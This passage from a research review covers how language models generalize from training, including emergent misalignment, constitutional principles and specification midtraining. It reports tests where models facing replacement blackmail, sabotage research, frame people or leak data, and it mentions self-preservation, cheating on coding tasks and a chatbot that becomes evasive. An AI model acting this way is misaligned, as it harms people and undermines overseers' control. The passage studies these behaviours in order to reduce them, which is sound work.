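Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil character. When they told the original models to be evil, harmfulness did not, on average, fall with distance from the training data, but the models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation between harmfulness and distance was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was +0.69 with the instruction. The contrast between instruction and fine-tuning is therefore clear in only some of the four models. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. In that case, both the features that Wang and colleagues found and the effect of distance would be real.

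Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict this unevenness, explaining between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's activations on each question beforehand. Scores after fine-tuning also correlated modestly with those of the pretrained model, at about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions. Some of the misalignment may therefore be behaviour from pretraining that returns as the model loses its safety training. In support of this, fine-tuning on human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment even when the researchers chose the answers with the most votes, though the most unpopular answers caused more.

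Lost safety training cannot be the main cause in every model. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Nadaf found that training on harmful data led to misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for harmless data spread over the same number of subjects.

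Response length mattered more for the recovery from misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore a model that had learned from insecure code. Rao and colleagues alternated harmful and safe financial advice and at first saw recovery within 40 examples. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment itself, but their result casts doubt on claims about how quickly it reverses, at least in studies that didn't match answer lengths.

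### Does good behaviour spread in the same way?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a model on specific examples of good behaviour improves its behaviour more generally. They wrote conversations for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve subject areas, each with criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations replacing 5 per cent of its usual reinforcement learning data, and compared it with another given the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

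In a narrower version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. On the test of general misalignment, the gain from 0.84 to 0.88 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Rewarding good conduct in medical conversations therefore improved conduct in code, which is upward generalization across subjects. It is less clear how far the effect rose through the hierarchy of values. Training on the health conversations rewarded beneficial behaviour broadly, so the model may be more honest in code because it was rewarded for honesty in medicine. To show that training one virtue improves others, researchers would have to reward only honesty and then test fairness or kindness.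 The comparison also doesn't show how much health conversations would have helped regardless of the reward, because the other model was trained on ordinary data instead of health conversations with a different reward.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a general trait behind the test scores. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.11. The strongest common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent in shuffled data. So there is some shared tendency toward good behaviour, but a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another. If these models differed mainly in how good they were overall, the correlations should be much higher.

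In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to requests about either harassment or illegal acts. Even in the least successful version, the rate of harmful responses to a general set of dangerous requests fell by about 56 percentage points. However, refusing is easy to generalize, and a model that had learned only to refuse anything that sounds harmful would also do well on this test.

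Del Pinal and colleagues also tested for effects beyond refusal. Another model had written the safe responses to follow one of four ethical outlooks: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-based or subordinate to humans. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model whether it agreed with 360 statements typical of these outlooks. They ranked each model's agreement with its own outlook against its agreement with the other three, and against the other models' agreement with that outlook. Added together, the two ranks gave a score of up to 8, where random answers would average 5. The narrow virtue-based and deontological models scored 8, the consequentialist model 7 and the subordinate model 5.

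Training on harassment or crime had carried over to general statements about duty or consequences. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the models had acquired particular ethical characters, because models that had only learned to be a general "good assistant" would not differ in this way. The virtue-based result is weaker evidence than the score suggests, since the original model already agreed with virtue ethics. Some of the training responses may also have used the vocabulary of their ethical outlook, in which case a model could favour those words without having adopted the outlook. Still, the same narrow requests led to different general views depending on the reasons in the responses, which is hard to explain if the only thing that spreads is "be good".

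### Why narrow examples may fail to keep the lesson narrow

Taken literally, the size principle rules all of this out. With 6,000 examples, it multiplies the odds in favour of a category of 2 cases over one of 50 by $25^{6000}$, a number with more than 8,000 digits, and no reasonable prior could offset that.

The likelihood used for word learning does not apply to fine-tuning. Xu and Tenenbaum's learner has to account for which examples appear, including why several in a row are Dalmatians. Fine-tuning trains a model only to predict or improve the response to a given prompt, so it doesn't require an explanation of why every question was about money. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, calculated no loss on the user's words.

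Suppose there are two hypothetical advisers, one reckless about everything and one reckless only about money, and each gives a reckless answer to a financial question with probability 0.9. After $n$ reckless financial answers, both have a likelihood of $0.9^n$, so the odds between them don't change. If pretraining makes the generally reckless adviser 20 times as probable as the other, the ratio is still 20 to 1 after 6,000 examples. The examples rule out a careful adviser but don't show whether the recklessness is limited to money. In word learning, the initial advantage of a privileged level soon disappears, but here it would last through any amount of narrow training.

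The same reasoning explains the security course. Even a careful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who needs it, so these examples are not evidence of malice. This explanation fits the original result, but not what Nadaf found when repeating the experiment in the smaller model.

It also implies that good examples on another subject should confine the bad behaviour to its original subject. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model that had learned from insecure code on correct health advice. Almost all the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. The insecure code and the health advice are both consistent with an adviser who is reckless only about code. The difference in length that misled Rao and colleagues could have affected how fast the model recovered, but it would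 not obviously explain why the insecure code persisted more than the broad misalignment.

Training on varied bad examples, however, should generalize further than training on uniform ones, just as the students generalized further from three kinds of dog. Saxe and colleagues' similarity rule implies the same. Nadaf tested this by dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects. Training one model on all four made misaligned answers more probable than merging four separately trained models did, but the extra effect was only about a tenth of the total. This extra effect reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. The models' actual answers were misaligned 26.9 per cent of the time after training on four subjects and 15.4 per cent on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

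If a model inferred only a general character trait, its answers would be equally bad on every subject, which is not what Li and colleagues found. But a Bayesian learner can also hold hypotheses of intermediate scope. Suppose it starts with the priors from the word example, giving 4 per cent to recklessness about money only, 57 per cent to recklessness in advice of any kind and 39 per cent to recklessness about everything. Without the size penalty, these probabilities would never change, and the lesson would apply fully to money, at 96 per cent to other advice and at 39 per cent to everything else. The effect would weaken with distance from money, however many examples the model saw.

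The account fails if these categories are kinds of conduct. Bad medical advice is just as dangerous when rewritten as code, so a model that grouped examples by vice should learn the same thing from both versions. But Li and colleagues found that such changes of format cut the effect by about half. Format must therefore be part of what the model treats as similar, alongside any vice or character the examples share.

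## When general values shape specific behaviour

Developers can also start from the general value. They can tell a model to be honest and hope that its advertisements will mention the gearbox fault, instead of correcting many answers about gearboxes. Developers have tried this downward generalization by writing a value into the instructions for a model that judges answers, by training a model on documents about the value, and by giving reasons in the example answers.

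### Specific principles and the good of humanity

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of two levels. The researchers used a method from Anthropic in which a language model, not a human rater, compares answers against written principles. They wanted to discourage five traits in a chatbot: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity of its own.

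A language model wrote nearly 99,000 questions to bring out these traits, such as how the chatbot would like to become more influential. A small chatbot answered each question twice. A 175-billion-parameter model then received the question, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a list, and gave the probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained a preference model to reproduce these probabilities.

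The two preference models used the same questions and answers but different lists of principles. The first list had four principles for each trait, such as choosing the answer that shows less desire for power. The second had nine principles about the good of humanity, such as choosing the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Any systematic difference between the models therefore comes from the principles.

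Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions related to the five traits. At the largest size, the model trained on specific principles did slightly better overall. The models trained on general principles did worst on self-identity, preferring the intended answer just under 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers suggest that self-identity is less closely connected to the good of humanity than the other traits are. It is unclear whom a chatbot harms by claiming an identity. The judging model may have applied the general value competently, but with a different boundary from the one the researchers drew. The specific principles on this trait were not very clear either, since one favoured answers that showed belief in the continuity of identity and another favoured answers that avoided implying that an AI system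 has a lasting identity.

On broader tests, the order reversed, and the general principles produced better preference models. One test measured ordinary harmlessness, using 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed, and another measured a mixture of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each list did better on the tests closest to its own breadth. This doesn't point to a privileged level, and the study didn't test a list of intermediate principles such as "be honest" or "avoid cruelty".

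The general list was also somewhat specific. Three of its nine principles contrast the good of humanity with an AI system's own interests, goals or desires, which comes close to describing a desire for power or self-preservation. A principle such as "choose the better answer" would have helped less with those traits.

Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes and found that the general principles seemed to work on the nine trait tests only at 175 billion parameters. But the same 175-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons used to train every size, so the smaller models only had to learn from those labels, not interpret the principles. They learned ordinary harmlessness fairly well. The models trained on specific principles also improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The result is therefore weak evidence about how large a model must be to apply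 a general value, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2023.

The researchers then used the general preference model to train chatbots with reinforcement learning. One chatbot also learned from human judgements of helpfulness, and it became nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained with explicit principles against harm. Another learned from the general principles alone and became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked about immortality and limitless power, it said it could not answer such questions. An answer with no opinions is unlikely to threaten humanity, so the general principles did not rule it out. Specific principles can also fail to rule out such answers, but it is harder to predict which specific behaviours will satisfy a single broad aim.

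### Traits, behaviours and breadth

A principle can also describe either what an assistant is like or what it should do. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared these framings in *C3AI*. They collected 185 principles from AI companies, members of the public and psychological theories, and had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. On average, the model's choices matched people's 57.8 per cent of the time.

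Principles about behaviours, such as avoiding advice, matched people's choices slightly more often than principles about traits, such as being reliable. The odds of a match were 5 per cent lower for traits, which would lower a 58 per cent match rate by just over one percentage point. Positive wording made more difference, raising the odds by 27 per cent over negative wording.

This comparison does not quite separate levels of abstraction, because the researchers classified "Humanity First", one of the broadest principles on the list, as a behaviour principle, and a trait can be as narrow as punctuality. The individual scores are more relevant to breadth. In conversations where people wanted help, the best principle was to choose the better answer, which matched their choices 68.5 per cent of the time. Some of the narrowest principles, such as avoiding financial advice, scored about 51 per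 cent overall, close to chance. However, most conversations have nothing to do with money, so in most of them a principle about financial advice gives the model no reason to prefer either answer. A fair comparison would test each narrow principle only on the conversations it covers.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on choices made with 58 of Anthropic's principles and compared its answers with the original model's. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B judged which answer followed each principle better. The table gives some of the highest and lowest scores.

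| Principle | Framing | Fine-tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---:|
| Non-aggression | Trait, negative | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | Behaviour, negative | 62% |
| Content safe for children | Trait, positive | 55% |
| Friendly response | Behaviour, positive | 26% |
| Humanity first | Behaviour, positive | 25% |
| Ethical sensitivity | Behaviour, negative | 23% |

The researchers suggest that models follow clear rules about actions more easily than positive, abstract principles. The low score for "humanity first" fits this explanation, but the model did about as badly on being friendly, which is hardly abstract. All the training conversations came from a dataset about harmful requests. If fine-tuning mainly made the model more cautious, the model would do well on principles that call for caution and badly on those that call for warmth, whatever their level of abstraction.

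### Cheese and the values behind it

In these experiments, general values affected behaviour through judgements about pairs of answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead trained a model on text about its values. Their method adds a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict documents that discuss its specification. Another language model writes these documents as ordinary prose, not sample conversations.

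In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different documents and then on the same conversations, which taught them preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. After the conversations, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since both copies learned from the same conversations, the documents must have caused the difference.

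The example fits the hierarchy of values well because preferring cream cheese for its low price is a specific case of valuing affordability. The conversations contain the specific case, and the documents link it to the general value. As with the two hypothetical reckless advisers, the conversations alone cannot change the odds between the two values, but the documents can change the model's starting odds.

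There is a simpler explanation, however. Documents full of praise for American things might make a model more pro-American even if it never learned anything about cheese. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by cheese training. To show that the two stages work together, one also has to subtract the effect of cheese training alone. If $T$ is the rate of answers that express the value, the quantity of interest is

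$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}).$$

The first bracket is the documents' effect with cheese training, and the second is their effect without it. Suppose the documents raise pro-American answers from 42 to 57 per cent with cheese training and from 40 to 55 per cent without it. The final model is more pro-American, but $I$ is zero, so the effect of the cheese preferences did not depend on the documents' interpretation of them.

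Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated $I$ in an approximate repetition of the experiment on six models.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama | −0.04 | **+0.16** |
| Gemma | **+0.12** | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | **+0.09** |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.20** | +0.01 |
| Granite | **+0.08** | **+0.06** |

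The bold figures are clearly above zero, and Gemma's figure for America is marginal. So the documents and the cheese preferences sometimes work together, but the effect is usually small and was clear for both values only in Granite. Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data and trained each version only once, so some of the variation may be noise.

Neither team varied how general the value in the documents was. Affordability and fondness for America are both much broader than a taste for cream cheese. A third set of documents could explain the same preference by a concern for affordable food. If the model then preferred cheap bread but not cheap clothes, the documents would control how broadly the model generalizes as well as in which direction. If it preferred cheap clothes too, it would be generalizing beyond the value stated in the documents.

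### Rules, reasons and subrules

The same method also changed more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues used a test in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can then prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The training conversations were single exchanges without tools or email. The table shows how often two Alibaba models behaved harmfully.

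| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then those conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the trained models the team had released and found similar rates, 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3. With enough conversations, Qwen3 came close to zero even without the documents, so for that model the documents mostly reduced the amount of training data needed.

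The values in this specification were fairly specific. The researchers wrote it to address self-preservation and goal protection. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should not assume that good ends justify bad means. The email test measures those same weaknesses, so the model generalized from these values to a new kind of case. A document that only told the model to be good might have had much less effect.

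Another experiment compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many subrules. The two longer specifications were the same length, and all three used the same amount of training data. Both longer specifications led to less harmful behaviour than the rules alone.

The additions differed more in their effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify harm. For example, a car dealer's chatbot might cite a confidentiality rule to hide the gearbox fault from a buyer.

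| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A list of subrules can exempt safety faults from confidentiality only if its author thought of that case. A model that has learned that confidentiality protects customers can apply that reason to cases nobody listed, which may be why reasons helped here. But the experiment used only five rules in one area, and subrules that covered the tested situations more closely might have done as well.

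### Correct actions with and without reasons

Anthropic found something similar while trying to correct its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first generated many dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved acceptably. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction to be open and honest, respect rules, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training the model on these responses. The new responses contained much more reasoning about ethics, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

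Both sets contained only responses that avoided the harmful action, and limiting all the sets to 8,000 responses gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the responses written with the instruction gave the second model better actions to imitate as well as better reasons. In one printed example without the instruction, the response is a refusal to sabotage a competing system. In an example with it, the response also includes plans to document the situation, object to the unfair criterion and use proper channels.

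Filtering could matter too. Without the instruction, the model presumably behaved badly more often in the hardest dilemmas, and the filter removed those responses. The first training set would then contain easier cases. To isolate the effect of the ethical reasoning, the researchers could delete it from the better responses and leave every action in place.

Training on a dataset unlike the tests was even more efficient. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical problem and asks the model for advice, while in the tests the model itself has to act. One user, for example, wants to let automatic systems defend a power grid with less human approval. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced harmful behaviour to roughly 1 per cent, the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas close to the tests. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader assessment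 of its conduct.

The last step in making the dataset mattered most. Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's specification, and rewrote the response to fit it more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent. So the general document influenced the model through many specific pieces of advice. Rewriting could change the conclusions, the reasons and the care taken over details, so this comparison doesn't show that the reasons alone were responsible for the effect.

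Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems act well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution does not mention the blackmail scenario and the stories were not about it. This is good evidence of downward generalization from a broad description of character, but it does not separate the effects of the general statements from those of the stories, which describe particular acts.

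### Are reasons more abstract than rules?

These results are often taken to favour general values over specific rules, on the following argument:

1. Models generalize better when training explains why an action is right.
2. The explanation for an action appeals to a more general value.
3. Models therefore learn better from general values than from specific rules.

Only some reasons for a rule are broader than the rule itself. Suppose a developer wants a model to tell buyers about known faults. "Because that is honest" places the act under a broader value. "Because a failed gearbox could cause an accident" mentions a consequence, and "because the buyer cannot inspect the gearbox" mentions a fact about the situation. The last two reasons are no broader than the rule, but they explain its purpose, which helps a model recognise when the rule applies.

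A general value can also be stated without a reason. "Be honest" is broader than the rule about faults, but it includes no reason why honesty matters. How broad an instruction is and whether it includes a reason can vary separately, as in these four instructions.

| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Tell buyers about known faults. | Tell buyers about known faults, because they cannot inspect the gearbox. |
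| General | Be honest. | Be honest, because people act on what you tell them. |

Li and colleagues compared the two versions in the top row and added a third with more specific rules. Their experiment does not cover the bottom row because no version had general values without rules. Kutasov and colleagues changed the explanations, the values mentioned and parts of the behaviour at once. Kundu and colleagues tested something close to the two entries in the left-hand column and found only a small difference on the specific traits. Rubrics written for single questions also did better than general criteria in the medical experiments with written standards, although other differences affected that comparison.

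An experiment could compare specific and general values, each with and without reasons, using the same number of documents and the same example actions in all four conditions. It should also include a value of intermediate breadth, because "be honest" and "be good" may have quite different effects. The researchers would then test the models on new car faults, other forms of honesty such as admitting mistakes, and other virtues such as kindness. If reasons help equally at every level, the advantage comes from explanation. If "be honest" without a reason works better than the specific rule with one, breadth matters more.

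The cheese experiment is the main exception to this criticism, since its explanations were broader values. It shows that a model can use a general value to interpret specific preferences. But it compared two broad values and did not test whether a broad value works better than a narrower one.

### Rules that training never showed

If a model has learned a general commitment, it should act on parts of that commitment that never appeared in its examples. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which sets qualifications and gives priority to crews that have had fewer voyages. Because the charter is fictional, a model cannot have learned its rules in pretraining.

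The charter has seven clauses. Documents described all seven, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Models with and without the documents learned those five almost perfectly. The table shows how often they followed the other two.

| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but a model that had learned to follow the charter as a whole should have scored much higher. Many of the documents also contained worked examples for the two missing clauses. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. Part of the apparent downward generalization therefore came from the specific examples.

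The result may underestimate how well models can apply values. Following an invented rule about a crew's previous voyages requires retaining its exact terms, whereas models learn a great deal about honesty before anyone writes a specification. A reminder that honesty matters may be enough for a model to recognise a new case. However, real values are less precise than the invented rules and leave more room for disagreement about what they require.

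Baines and colleagues also examined what happens when examples conflict with the documents. In the basic version, the charter favoured the lowest-cost crew in all 8,192 examples. A GLM model trained on charter documents then followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when the charter and cost conflicted. Changing 164 examples, or 2 per cent, to favour cost over the charter reduced this to 13 per cent. In the reverse case, examples that favoured the charter reduced a preference for low cost from 92 to 46 per cent.

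The 2 per cent figure makes this weakness look more extreme than it is. The other 98 per cent of the examples fit both motives, so they give no evidence about which one the model should adopt. All the evidence comes from the 164 conflicting examples, and all of them contradict the documents. Suppose the documents had made the charter motive a million times as probable as the cost motive. Suppose also that a clerk who cares about cost picks the cheaper crew in 99 per cent of conflicts, while a clerk who follows the charter picks it by mistake in 1 per cent. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of cost by 99, so three examples nearly cancel the millionfold advantage. After 164 of them, a good learner should adopt the cost motive.

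The practical problem remains because real training data contain mistakes. If a few of a developer's examples reward hiding faults and the rest do not test honesty, those few may determine what the model learns. The email experiment was somewhat less sensitive to contradictory examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the conversations with ones that contradicted the specification, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents, compared with 65 per cent without them. Unlike the rest of the developer's examples, the remaining conversations in this experiment actively supported the specification.

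### Stating a value and acting on it

After the 164 conflicting examples, the GLM model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Only its choices of crew had changed. In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A developer who tested these models by asking about their values would not have noticed the problem.

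Researchers at Google DeepMind found the same gap in 2026 when they trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Fine-tuning on examples worked better, but it could make the model apply a trait too broadly. After training on many examples where asking for clarification was sensible, one model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set included too few cases where the model should simply answer.

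The gap also appears when researchers compare short choices with longer answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) presented ten models of modest size with 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is associated with values including honesty and courage, and silence with privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used each model's choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each of 301 values.

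They then asked the same models for five, ten or twenty arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected the models' most important values. They treated a value that usually appeared early as strongly preferred. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Preferences from long answers with different numbers of arguments also correlated only weakly with each other. Models with further training after pretraining were somewhat more consistent.

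Part of the weakness may come from the measurements. If repeated estimates from the short choices correlate with each other at $r_{xx}$ and repeated estimates from the long answers at $r_{yy}$, random error normally limits the correlation between the two to about

$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

With values of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, it could reach only 0.59 even if the underlying preferences were identical. The order of arguments is also an indirect measure, because a model may begin with the argument that is easiest to explain. The results are still a reason to be cautious about predicting a model's long answers from its questionnaire choices.

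Nair and Wang also report that models made less specific arguments for the values they preferred more strongly. They call an argument more specific if it develops its main claim through a longer chain of supporting points. This doesn't depend on how abstract the value is, since an argument for a general value like honesty can describe one faulty gearbox in great detail.

Researchers also disagree about whether values learned from documents survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of documents about badly behaved AI systems tended to disappear after a model learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, training on documents about well-behaved systems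 gave much the same results as training on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training. Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as its documents, which may be why the documents' effect lasted.
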